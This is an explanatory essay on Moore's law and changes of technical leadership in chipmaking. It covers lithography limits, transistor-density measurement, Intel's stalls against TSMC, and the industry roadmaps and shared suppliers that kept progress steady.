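# Changes of technical leadership in chipmaking under the steady trend of Moore's law

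## Transistors, process nodes and the firms that make chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Chipmakers have kept roughly to that pace for half a century, but the leading firm has changed. Intel, the American processor company, made denser chips than anyone else for years, then lost that position to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns. This history raises the question of whether one firm can be far ahead of the rest while its industry progresses smoothly, which people now also ask about the companies developing AI.

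### What Moore observed

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through silicon from one contact, the source, to another, the drain, and an electrode between them, the gate, turns the flow on or off. Manufacturers build billions of transistors on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across in modern factories, and then cut it into chips. The whole wafer goes through each manufacturing step at once, so the cost depends mostly on the number of wafers and steps, and hardly at all on how many transistors each wafer holds. Doubling the number of transistors in the same area therefore cuts the cost of each by about half, provided the finer process does not cost much more.

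Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip company, when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon and package among them, but also made a faulty component more likely. Past some point, the losses outweighed the saving, so at any date one number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. He said it had been doubling roughly every year and expected this to continue for at least ten more years, which gave 65,000 by 1975. His evidence was thin, since according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* he had drawn a line through five points.

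Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Gordon Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. Since 1959 the component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever circuit and device design, which had steadily reduced the area wasted on wiring and on the gaps between components. He thought such cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four. Without further gains of this kind, he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. People now call this slower rate Moore's law.

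Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and reduced the power it used. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (Etiemble, 2022) sets out the rules behind this pattern, which engineers call Dennard scaling. Each generation cut every length to 0.7 of its old value, so a transistor took up about half its old area (0.7 × 0.7). Voltage and capacitance also fell to 0.7 of their old values, and the circuit could run about 1.4 times as fast. The power that a switching circuit draws is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it also fell by about half (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4). A chipmaker could therefore put twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without using more power. Leakage and heat then ended this pattern. Clock speeds had reached 3 GHz by 2008 and were still only 5 to 6 GHz in 2022, although density kept rising.

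### Yield

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, measures the losses in Moore's cost argument. If 20 specks of dust, each enough to ruin a chip, land at random on a wafer with room for 100 chips, about 82 chips survive, because a few are hit more than once. If the chips are four times as large, only 25 fit, and the same 20 specks leave about 11 working. Yield falls from 82% to 44%, though the factory is just as clean. This trade-off is one reason IRDS's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023), a forecast by engineers from across the industry, treats several small chips in one package as an alternative to one large chip.

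Whether a new process is worth using also depends on its yield. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old process makes 100 chips per wafer, of which 80 work. A new process halves the area of every transistor, so 200 of the same chips fit on a wafer, but only 30% of them work, which leaves 60 good chips. A firm can therefore lead in transistor density and still have little reason to sell chips made on its new process. Gordon Moore correctly wrote in 1965 that no fundamental obstacle stood in the way of 100% yield and that "only the engineering effort is needed," but that effort can take years.

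### Why a "7 nm" chip has nothing 7 nm long

A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology. Companies have usually sold each node under a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 22 nm or 7 nm. This length used to describe actual features of the chip. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore traces it to the length of the transistor's gate and the half-pitch of the metal wiring (half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next), which were about the same size for decades. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which doubled transistor density.

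In the mid-1990s, node names stopped matching gate lengths. Chipmakers shrank the gate more than any other feature because a shorter gate switches faster, and transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Later the gate almost stopped shrinking, and gates became longer than the node name suggested. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a half-pitch of 40 nm, and fins (the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) 8 nm wide. At the 7 nm node, gates were 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*.

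The numbers in node names kept falling regardless. EDACafe (2020) quotes a complaint from the IRDS that each new number had become simply 70% of the previous one. Repeatedly multiplying 14 by 0.7 gives values that round to 10, 7, 5 and 3.

Each company chooses its own node names, so two firms' nodes with the same number may differ in transistor density. When announcing a new naming scheme, Intel (2021) said that node names had stopped matching gate lengths in 1997. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Process Roadmap Through 2025* explains that Intel kept the same transistors but renamed its 10 nm Enhanced SuperFin technology "Intel 7" to line up with the names used by TSMC and Samsung, the Korean electronics company.

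### Printing with light

How small features can get depends first on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on a wafer with light. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. The machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wafer then moves slightly for the next copy. Chemicals wash away part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats this process for each layer, which has to line up with the ones below.

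A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest set of parallel lines that one exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. In ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, the factor k1 stands for everything else, such as the angle at which light strikes the mask. ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. The limit exists because a mask of fine lines splits the light into separate beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The optics must catch at least two of these beams to form an image of the lines. At 0.25, the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, and if the lines were any finer, one beam would miss the lens.

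Before extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the best machines used 193 nm light and held a liquid between the lens and the wafer. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but the liquid raises that limit. The machine in *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) had an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm. With those figures, the formula gives a k1 of about 0.255, which left almost no room to reduce it further. The table uses a k1 of 0.28, a more comfortable value for production.

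| Machine | Wavelength | k1 | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 0.28 | 1.35 | about 40 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.32 | 0.33 | about 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.32 | 0.55 | about 8 nm |

EUV cuts the wavelength by a factor of 14 but also reduces the aperture by three quarters, so the lines get only about three times finer. High-NA EUV, the next generation of machine, recovers some of the aperture with wider-angle optics. The last two results match the resolutions of 13 nm and 8 nm given in ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

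The formula covers only the light, and effects in the resist and during etching cancel some of the gain. The Belgian research centre imec reports in *High NA EUV lithography* that it printed lines at a half-pitch of 8 nm in 2024, exactly the optical limit, but the finest metal lines it made in 2025 had half-pitches of 9 to 10 nm.

### Multi-patterning

Chip designs reached the 40 nm limit well before EUV machines were ready for the factory. The industry's earlier joint forecast, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Lithography* (2011), put the end of single exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm, which matches the formula. The roadmap figures that Samuel Moore cites for the 5 nm node include wires at a half-pitch of 18 nm, too fine for a 193 nm machine to print in a single exposure, however it is adjusted.

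The limit applies to the lines in a single exposure, so a chipmaker can get around it by building one pattern through several rounds, a technique called multi-patterning. ITRS describes two ways of doing this. One, pitch splitting, puts every other line on one mask and the rest on another, so that each exposure prints widely spaced lines and the second set lands in the gaps left by the first. If the second mask is misaligned by a few nanometres, half the lines on the chip end up too close to their neighbours.

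Spacer patterning avoids that second critical exposure. The factory prints one set of lines, lays a thin film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Each pass halves the spacing, so two passes take it from 40 nm to 20 nm and then to 10 nm. Wires at 18 nm are slightly too fine for one pass (doubling), so the chipmaker needs either two passes (quadrupling) or a single exposure with EUV. The walls can only follow the lines that the first exposure printed, which restricts the shapes designers can use, and a further mask has to cut the walls to length.

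The number of patterning rounds rose with each generation. SEMI's *Changes and Challenges Abound in Multi-Patterning Lithography* describes single exposure at the 28 nm node, double patterning at 14 nm and triple patterning at 10 nm. Each extra round takes time and money and lowers yield by adding another chance of misalignment or contamination. Chipmakers accepted this because EUV was not ready. Ru-Gun Liu, a vice president at imec, told Semiconductor Engineering in *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms* that multi-patterning filled in while the industry waited for EUV to mature and reach a competitive cost, and that the same thing is happening again ahead of high-NA EUV. According to imec, the most demanding layers of one coming node would need three or four masks on a standard EUV machine but only one on a high-NA machine. By 2023, IRDS had concluded that EUV would not replace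 multi-patterning and that chipmakers would probably use the two together.

### Who makes chips, and who buys from whom

For most of its history, Intel was an integrated manufacturer, which designed its own chips and made them in its own factories. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers include Apple and Nvidia, which design chips but leave the manufacturing to others, and can take a new design to a rival foundry if it offers something better. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make one of its 2015 phone processors. According to Etiemble, TSMC had 55% of the foundry market in 2021, and Samsung was second with 17%. The two categories overlap somewhat, since Samsung makes chips for itself as well as for customers, and Intel launched Intel Foundry Services in 2021 to win orders from other firms.

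Integrated manufacturers and foundries both buy their tools from equipment makers. For lithography, that mostly means ASML, which gets its optics from the German company Zeiss. ASML (2010) reported that 18 of the world's 20 largest chipmakers used its immersion machines. Far fewer firms now compete at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on its 7 nm process in 2018, and by 2020, by Samuel Moore's count, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the most advanced nodes. A recent EUV machine costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

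All three of those companies had at least one high-NA machine by July 2025, according to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025). The leading chipmakers therefore buy lithography machines from the same supplier. If one of them is years ahead, the machine alone is unlikely to explain the lead. How early the firm adopted the machine and how soon it made good chips with it probably matter more.

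## How transistor density is measured and what the industry trend leaves out

Finding out which chipmaker leads, and by how much, requires a measure defined the same way at every firm. Node names stopped being such a measure in the 1990s. In March 2017 Mark Bohr, a senior Intel engineer, proposed that every chipmaker publish its transistor density, calculated with the same formula. Analysts have since used this formula to compare firms, and most of the densities below come from it.

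### Bohr's formula

Designers build most of a chip's logic (the circuits that compute) out of ready-made blocks, which engineers call standard cells. Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, picked two very common ones. A NAND gate with two inputs is tiny, with four transistors. A scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and lets engineers read it out during testing, is much larger. The formula averages the two:

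density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. The result is in millions of transistors per square millimetre, the unit used for every density in this section.

For example, the densest cells in Intel's 10 nm process are 272 nm high. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next, is 54 nm, and each cell is a whole number of gate pitches wide. A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, so its four transistors take up 272 × 162 nm, a density of 90.8 million transistors per square millimetre. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, from the chip newsletter Angstronomics, counts 32 transistors in a flip-flop 19 gate pitches wide, a density of 114.7. The average, weighted 0.6 for the NAND gate and 0.4 for the flip-flop, is 100.3. Intel's own figure is 100.8. WikiChip's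 *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*, which assumed a more compact flip-flop, gives 102.9, so differences of 2 or 3% between sources mean little.

Engineers used to compare processes by multiplying the gate pitch by the metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. By that measure, Intel's move from 14 nm to 10 nm increased density about 1.9 times. The actual increase was 2.7 times, as Mistry set out in *10 nm technology leadership* (2017), because Intel had also redesigned the cells, which the old measure didn't account for. Intel placed an electrical contact on top of the gate instead of beside it, which saved about 10% of the area. It also left one idle gate between neighbouring cells instead of two, which saved about 20%.

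Intel stood to benefit from the new formula. On the day it promoted the formula, it also estimated that TSMC's and Samsung's 10 nm processes had about half the density of its own, as Merritt reported in *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (2017). But others can check Intel's figure with an electron microscope. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found Intel's first 10 nm processor in a Lenovo laptop and reported the same density as Intel, 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter, in *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018).

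### Why real chips are usually less dense

The quoted figure is the density of the densest cells a process offers. Fast circuits need larger cells, with more fins to carry more current. Angstronomics calculates that TSMC's 5 nm process fits 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre in its dense cells but only 92.3 million in its high-performance ones. Nvidia's H100, a large AI chip, averages roughly the lower figure. According to AnandTech's *IBM Creates First 2nm Chip*, the fastest parts of a processor are often half as dense as the quoted number, because tighter packing would cause power and heat problems.

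On-chip memory, by contrast, raises a chip's transistor density. Processors keep the data they need most in a cache made of SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors per bit. One such cell on TSMC's 7 nm process covers 0.027 square micrometres, or 222 million transistors per square millimetre, more than twice the density of the logic. The formula leaves memory out, so a chip with a very large cache can exceed its process's official density, as WikiChip points out. Bohr also rejected the simplest measure, the number of transistors on a chip divided by its area, because two chips from the same factory can differ widely on it if one has more cache or runs faster. He asked firms to publish the size of their memory cell separately.

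Some quoted densities are wrong. For years, analysts and journalists put TSMC's 5 nm process at about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, and ASML showed a figure above 180 million. TSMC had not published the dimensions of its transistors, only the improvement in density over its 7 nm process, which SemiWiki gives as about 1.84 times for logic. People got 171 million by multiplying the 7 nm density by that ratio. Doubts arose when Apple released the first 5 nm chip, the A14, with 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. Phone processors had usually come close to the formula's figure, but this one was more than 20% below it. Angstronomics then measured transistors in microscope images of a later Apple chip. The cells were 210 nm high with a gate pitch of 51 nm, which gives a density of 137.6 million. A density of 171 million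 would have required cells about 180 nm high and a gate pitch of 48 nm.

TSMC had not exactly lied, since it had designed the same processor core for both processes and compared the areas. But a designer can make a core smaller by letting it run more slowly, so the ratio depends on which two versions the company chooses to compare. The newest point on a chart of the industry trend is often an announced improvement like this rather than a measurement.

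### The trend as a maximum over firms

Each firm's density at a given date is the highest density among the processes it then has in volume production, meaning that it makes them in commercial quantities. Plotted over time, this is a staircase. It stays flat while the firm develops its next process and jumps when that process reaches volume. The industry best is the highest of these staircases at each date:

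industry best(t) = max[density of firm 1(t), density of firm 2(t), ...]

When people draw Moore's law as a line of leading-edge densities, they are plotting this maximum, which depends on one firm at a time. In an invented example, suppose the industry best goes from 100 to 200 to 400 over four years. The second firm might go from 90 to 180 to 360, always close behind, or it might stay at 90 and end up with less than a quarter of the leader's density. The industry best is the same in both cases, and it would also be the same if the two firms had taken turns leading.

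The trend line does limit how quickly a firm can fall behind the leader. A firm that is level with the leader and then stops improving falls behind exactly as fast as the industry's best density rises. If density doubles every two years, the leader's density is 1.4 times the firm's after one year, 2 times after two years and 5.7 times after five. The gap can open faster only if the leader rises above the trend, which bends the line upward.

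The usual chart makes gaps between firms hard to see, even when it includes every firm. Doubling every two years for fifty years is a 33-million-fold increase, so the vertical axis has to be logarithmic, with equal distances for equal ratios. On that axis, a firm with less than half the leader's density sits about 5% of the chart's height below the leader.

### Intel and TSMC from 2014 to 2025

The table gives the two firms' transistor densities at the end of selected years, with the process in brackets where it changed. The last column starts from the density of Intel's 14 nm process and doubles every two years.

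| End of | Intel | TSMC | TSMC ÷ Intel | Two-year pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 37.5 (14 nm) | about 29 (20 nm) | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| 2017 | 37.5 | 52.5 (10 nm) | 1.4 | 106 |
| 2018 | 37.5 | 90.6 (7 nm) | 2.4 | 150 |
| 2019 | 100.8 (10 nm) | 90.6 | 0.9 | 212 |
| 2020 | 100.8 | 137.6 (5 nm) | 1.4 | 300 |
| 2022 | 100.8 | about 197 (N3) | 2.0 | 600 |
| 2023 | 122.8 (Intel 4) | 215 (N3E) | 1.8 | 849 |
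| 2025 | 184 to 238 (18A) | 236 to 313 (N2) | 1.3 | 1,697 |

Intel's transistor density did not increase for five years. The company had planned to start making 10 nm chips in the second half of 2017, but too few of them worked, and volume production began only in 2019. The processor that TechInsights took apart in 2018 came from a small early run, so it is not counted here. Meanwhile, TSMC introduced two new processes, and by the end of 2018 its density was 2.4 times Intel's.

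By then Intel trailed Samsung as well as TSMC. Samsung's 8 nm process, which also entered production in 2018, had a density of about 61, so TSMC's density was at most 1.5 times that of its nearest rival. The ratio of 2.4 compares TSMC with Intel, the former leader, so it overstates TSMC's lead over the rest of the industry.

The date when TSMC overtook Intel in density depends on the method. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (2018) put Intel slightly ahead in 2017 and expected TSMC to lead from 2018, but it used its own measure and included estimates for future processes. By Bohr's formula and actual production, TSMC passed Intel in 2017. That year Intel described its rivals' 10 nm processes as similar in density to its own 14 nm, but another Intel estimate put them at half of 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, which is about a third denser than its 14 nm.

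It is also uncertain whether Intel took the lead in 2019. A reader's comment on AnandTech, which is weak evidence, puts an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process at 114, which would have kept TSMC ahead. Intel's 100.8 is also for its densest cells, and the less dense cells it offered for fast processors came to about 60. The Intel 4 figure of 122.8, by contrast, is for high-performance cells, the only kind that process offered. It is well below the figure for TSMC's densest cells but above the 92.3 of TSMC's high-performance 5 nm cells, which had been in production since 2020.

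### The newest processes

Density estimates for the generation that went into volume production in late 2025 differ by about a third. When TSMC presented N2, its 2 nm process, at the industry's main technical conference in December 2024, it gave neither pitches nor the size of the memory cell, so outsiders have had to estimate the density. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, called it a marketing paper. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports TechInsights figures of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, 238 for Intel's 18A and 231 for Samsung's SF2. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives much lower figures from unnamed sources, 236 for N2 and 184 for 18A.

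TSMC said that N2 is more than 1.15 times as dense as its previous process. Multiplying the 215 for N3E by 1.15 gives about 247, close to the lower estimate. But the same method produced the false figure of 171, and TSMC's ratio may describe a mixture of logic, memory and other circuits, which would understate the gain in logic. The two sets of estimates probably also assume different cells.

The estimates differ much less on the density ratio between the two processes. N2 is 1.32 times as dense as 18A by the higher figures and 1.28 times by the lower ones. The ratio between two firms' densities can be fairly reliable even when neither density is reliable, as long as one analyst estimated both in the same way.

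Process leadership depends on speed and yield as well as density. Jones believes 18A is the fastest process of its generation, followed by N2. The ranking starts from older processes on which TSMC and Samsung both made the same Apple chip, then adds the improvements each company has announced since. Tom's Hardware reasonably calls this method debatable, given how announced improvements affected the 5 nm figure. TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison* puts the yield of Samsung's SF2 at only 50 to 60%.

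The same TrendForce report gives 237 for the 2 nm process of Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, which is almost the same as N2. Rapidus had made a test chip but was aiming for volume production in 2027, so its process does not yet count toward the industry best. The choice of date also matters for established firms. TSMC began volume production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025, but Apple did not announce its first 2 nm chip, the M6, until August 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Apple gives 2nm debut to Mac, not iPhone*). A chart based on products would place N2 a year later.

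### Turning a density gap into years

A gap of 2.4 times is 1.27 doublings. At two years per doubling, Intel was about 2.5 years behind TSMC at the end of 2018.

Intel caught up much sooner than that. It was making its 10 nm chips in volume in 2019, about a year after TSMC's 7 nm process arrived, and they were slightly denser than TSMC's. Converting a density gap into years assumes that the company behind improves at the trend's pace, but Intel had one large improvement almost ready, and it closed most of the gap as soon as it worked.

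Intel's earlier lead, by contrast, lasted longer than its density advantage suggested. By Intel's own account, its 14 nm process in 2014 was about 1.3 times as dense as competing ones, a gap that would take nine months to close if density doubled every two years. Its rivals took about three years, four times as long, and matched that density only in 2017, because their next generation brought little extra density.

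The same density ratio represents a longer lead in time when progress is slower. In 2025, TSMC's transistor density was 1.3 times Intel's, which is a lead of nine months if density doubles every two years. But density has risen much more slowly than that since 2020, and at the slower pace the same ratio is a lead of one and a half to two and a half years.

### Stalls and leaps

When the leading chipmaker stalls, the industry's best density stops rising until another company passes the leader's old mark. This happened when Intel's 10 nm process was delayed. Had it arrived on schedule, the industry best would have been about 101 million transistors per square millimeter at the end of 2017, instead of 52.5. TSMC's 7 nm process reached 90.6 within the following year. The delay therefore left the industry best at about half of its potential for less than a year, then about 10% below it until 2019.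 Intel lost two years and its lead, but a chart of the industry best shows only a small dent.

The industry line tracks only the highest density, so it doesn't show when a follower stalls. GlobalFoundries did not hold the record when it dropped out in 2018, so the line didn't change. The line also doesn't show Intel's stall after 2020, when Intel was a follower. Intel stayed at 100.8 million transistors per square millimeter until 2023, while TSMC went from 137.6 to 215. At the end of 2022, TSMC's density was twice Intel's, a gap nearly as wide as in 2018.

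If one chipmaker had leapt ahead by starting volume production at a density of 400 in 2018, the line would have risen by a factor of four or more in a single step and then probably stayed flat for years while the others caught up. These figures show no such jump. Intel's steps of 2.5 and 2.7 times were within the trend, because the first took about three years, Intel had planned three for the second, and doubling every two years gives a factor of 2.8 in three years. The largest step above trend in Intel's published series was from 45 nm to 32 nm, when density rose 2.3 times in two years instead of doubling.

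The large gaps in this record therefore all opened when one firm stopped increasing its transistor density while another continued. A smooth trend line is good evidence that no firm jumped far ahead of the trend, but it doesn't show whether the others kept up.

The industry maximum also rises more steadily than the densities of individual firms. When several firms are close to the lead, one firm's failure has little effect on the maximum, provided they do not all fail together. But only three firms remain at the leading edge. If two of them fall far behind, the maximum will follow a single company, and that company's next failure will be fully visible in the trend.

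### How much the trend has slowed

The doubling time is the number of years divided by the number of doublings. The table uses Intel's densities, from Mistry, for the first period and the industry's best densities for the later periods.

| Period | Density | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2014 | 3.3 to 37.5 | 2.0 years |
| 2014 to 2020 | 37.5 to 137.6 | 3.2 years |
| 2020 to 2025 | 137.6 to between 236 and 313 | 4.2 to 6.4 years |

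The exact doubling times depend on where each period starts and ends, because density rises in steps and the dates are whole years, but growth has clearly slowed. If density had kept doubling every two years after 2014, it would have reached about 1,700 by the end of 2025, five to seven times what TSMC achieved. The mistaken figure of 171 for TSMC's 5 nm process made the slowdown look smaller than it was. With that figure, the doubling time for 2014 to 2020 is 2.7 years; with the correct figure of 137.6, it is 3.2 years.

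Intel denied in 2017 that there was a slowdown. Mistry argued that the company was taking larger steps at longer intervals and so kept the same average rate. Feldman (2017), in *Intel Holds Pep Rally for Moores Law*, thought Intel had recast the law to fit slower shrinkage. Mistry's arithmetic was correct for the schedule Intel had announced, since a 2.7-fold increase in density over three years is a doubling every 2.1 years. But the step actually came in 2019, which makes the rate a doubling every 3.5 years.

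Much of the other evidence that looks more favourable to Moore's law measures something other than density. Sun, Agostini and colleagues collected data on 4,031 processors and graphics chips released since 2000 for *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) and found that the number of transistors per chip was still growing exponentially. Part of that growth came from larger chips, as it had in Moore's own analysis of 1975, so the count can stay on trend after density has fallen below it. The data also lack key figures for Intel processors from 2014 on, the years in which Intel's progress stalled, because Intel had stopped publishing transistor counts and chip sizes. Foundries measure their processes differently, so Sun and colleagues sensibly used only chips made by TSMC to analyse density, but this limited the analysis to the one firm that was still advancing.

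Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the current doubling time at more than three years and proposes a curve that bends gradually:

log(density) = a × x / ln(x) + b, where x is the number of years since 1943

This curve fits the long record, but it bends very little. Its slope in 2022 is about a sixth lower than in 1970, so a doubling time of two years would have lengthened to about two years and five months. The slowdown since 2014 has been much sharper. A steady rate followed by a distinct break probably describes the last two decades better than one smooth curve.

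### Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking

All of these figures describe logic, and memory density has improved less. TSMC's SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nm to 0.021 at 5 nm in 2020. N3E, which followed in 2023, has logic 56% denser than that of the 5 nm process but uses an SRAM cell of the same size.

This cancels much of the gain for a whole chip. According to Angstronomics, TSMC's rough guide for a typical chip is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and also shrink very little. If only the logic gets smaller, moving such a chip from 5 nm to N3E reduces its area by 18%. Even doubling the logic density would reduce the area by only 25%, whereas Moore's law in its classic form would have halved it.

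TSMC described the memory cell in its N2 process as its densest yet, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024). Estimates put the cell at about 0.0175 square micrometres, a 20% gain in density in five years. TSMC itself published only the density of complete memory arrays, which is harder to compare because arrays also contain wiring and control circuits. Jones calculates that these took up about a third of the area at 7 nm and that their share changes from one process to the next.

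Intel's memory cell on 18A measures about 0.021 square micrometres, a size TSMC reached in 2020. TSMC leads by five years, but its memory cells are now only 1.2 times as dense as Intel's.

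## What keeps the industry on a steady pace

Chip density roughly doubled every two years for decades, though growth has slowed since 2014. The forces that kept this pace steady would also tend to keep chipmakers at similar technical levels. Companies work from shared roadmaps, buy the same machines and learn from one another's production. They also spend far more on research than they used to, which has sustained the trend but driven most of them away from the leading edge.

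### Shared roadmaps

A chipmaker cannot move to a finer process alone. It needs a better lithography machine, a resist that reacts properly to the machine's light, and new masks and etching tools, and much of this comes from other companies. These suppliers need to know years ahead what will be needed and when, because a resist maker that finishes two years early has nobody to sell to, and finishing two years late would hold up everyone else.

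In 1988, American chip companies that were losing sales to Japanese rivals set up a research consortium, SEMATECH, with a yearly subsidy from the US government. Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, recounts that SEMATECH later published a technology roadmap every two years, listing the obstacles to the next generation of equipment and possible ways around them. In 1998 the roadmap became an international one, the ITRS, which looked 15 years ahead. The ITRS ended in 2016, and the IRDS took its place.

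Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines. According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), this is why Gordon Moore and his closest associates promoted the law and established the roadmaps. Lécuyer argues that Intel's skillful handling of the roadmaps helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Companies behind the leader can use a public timetable to set their targets, but it probably helps most the company whose own plans it matches.

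### Did the law fulfil itself?

Many writers treat Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expect density to double every two years and plan for it. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that the law looked so accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore changed the doubling time in 1975. He expected the slowdown to take about five years to arrive, because a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, would soon leave designers little wasted space to remove. That memory failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore's new doubling rate was right, but he overestimated the number of components. Analysts also changed which chips they plotted. In the late 1970s, microprocessors held fewer transistors than memory chips and would have fallen below the line, so the curve came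 to describe memory chips.

The roadmaps allow a better test because they put the industry's expectations in writing. In the 1990s they were based on a three-year interval between generations of equipment, but Pillai notes that new generations arrived every two years. If companies had simply followed the plan, progress would have been slower. They may have tried to beat the published dates because each knew that its rivals had read the same document, but in that case rivalry determined the pace and the plan only set a minimum speed.

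A later forecast was more accurate. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the 2010 update expected growth to slow at the end of 2013 to a doubling every three years. The industry's best density took 3.2 years to double between 2014 and 2020. Intel was still planning for the old pace in 2017 and missed it because too few of its chips worked, so the slowdown wasn't simply a result of lower expectations. Expectations probably affect how much companies spend and when their suppliers are ready, but they can't ensure that a process produces enough working chips.

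### The same machines for everyone

Pillai wanted to know why microprocessors improved so quickly in the 1990s and so much more slowly afterwards. Their speed on standard test programs rose by about 28% a year up to 1989, 50% a year in the 1990s and 23% a year from 2001 to 2008. In his model, toolmakers bring out better equipment at irregular intervals, and a chipmaker waits until it has fallen a certain distance behind the best equipment on sale before it buys. Two things then determine growth:

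growth in speed = (1 + 2α) × rate at which new equipment shrinks transistors

Here α measures how well designers turn extra transistors into speed. The number of transistors per chip grows at twice the rate of shrinkage, whatever α is, so in this model the trend in Moore's law comes entirely from the toolmakers.

Between 1971 and 2008 Intel adopted 14 generations of equipment, which shrank its transistors from 10 micrometres to 45 nanometres. The average time between generations fell from 4.35 years before 1990 to about two years afterwards. Pillai concludes that in the 1990s equipment multiplied the growth rate by 2.13, while Intel's designs multiplied it by only 1.24. Equipment kept arriving at almost the same rate after 2000, but growth slowed because overheating forced Intel to give up its old approach to design, and the new one, which put several processor cores on a chip, made poorer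 use of the extra transistors.

Multiplied together, these two factors give 2.6, but growth rose by a factor of only 1.79. The equipment factor of 2.13 comes from the waiting times alone, which assumes that every generation shrank transistors by the same proportion. By Pillai's own averages, each generation reduced transistor length to 0.6 of its previous value before 1990 and 0.7 after, so the steps became smaller as well as more frequent. Allowing for the smaller steps reduces the equipment factor to about 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.24 is close to the observed 1.79. Equipment still accounts for the larger part of the acceleration, though less than Pillai's figures suggest, and this estimate is based on only 13 waiting times.

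This affects technical leads because toolmakers sell to more than one customer. ASML supplies all the leading chipmakers, so none of them can get a finer lithography machine that the others can't order. A company that falls behind can also skip some equipment improvements. Pillai estimates that Intel itself upgraded only once for every four improvements that toolmakers released.

### Learning from rivals

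Chipmakers get better at making a chip as they produce more of it. Early in production, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty, but with experience that share can fall below 10%. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) attribute the improvement to deliberate work on raising yields and cutting costs, not just to producing more chips.

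How much of this learning reaches competitors? Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, using prices and quarterly shipments for 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each company's market share, on the theory that companies with lower costs win larger shares. They then assumed that cost falls with experience, which they defined as follows, with all output counted from the start of production:

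experience = own output + a × output of other firms in the country + b × output of firms abroad

The parameters a and b measure how much a company learns from each chip a rival makes, as a fraction of what it learns from each chip of its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a company learned about three times as much from its own chip as from a rival's, and it made no difference which country the rival was in. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20%.

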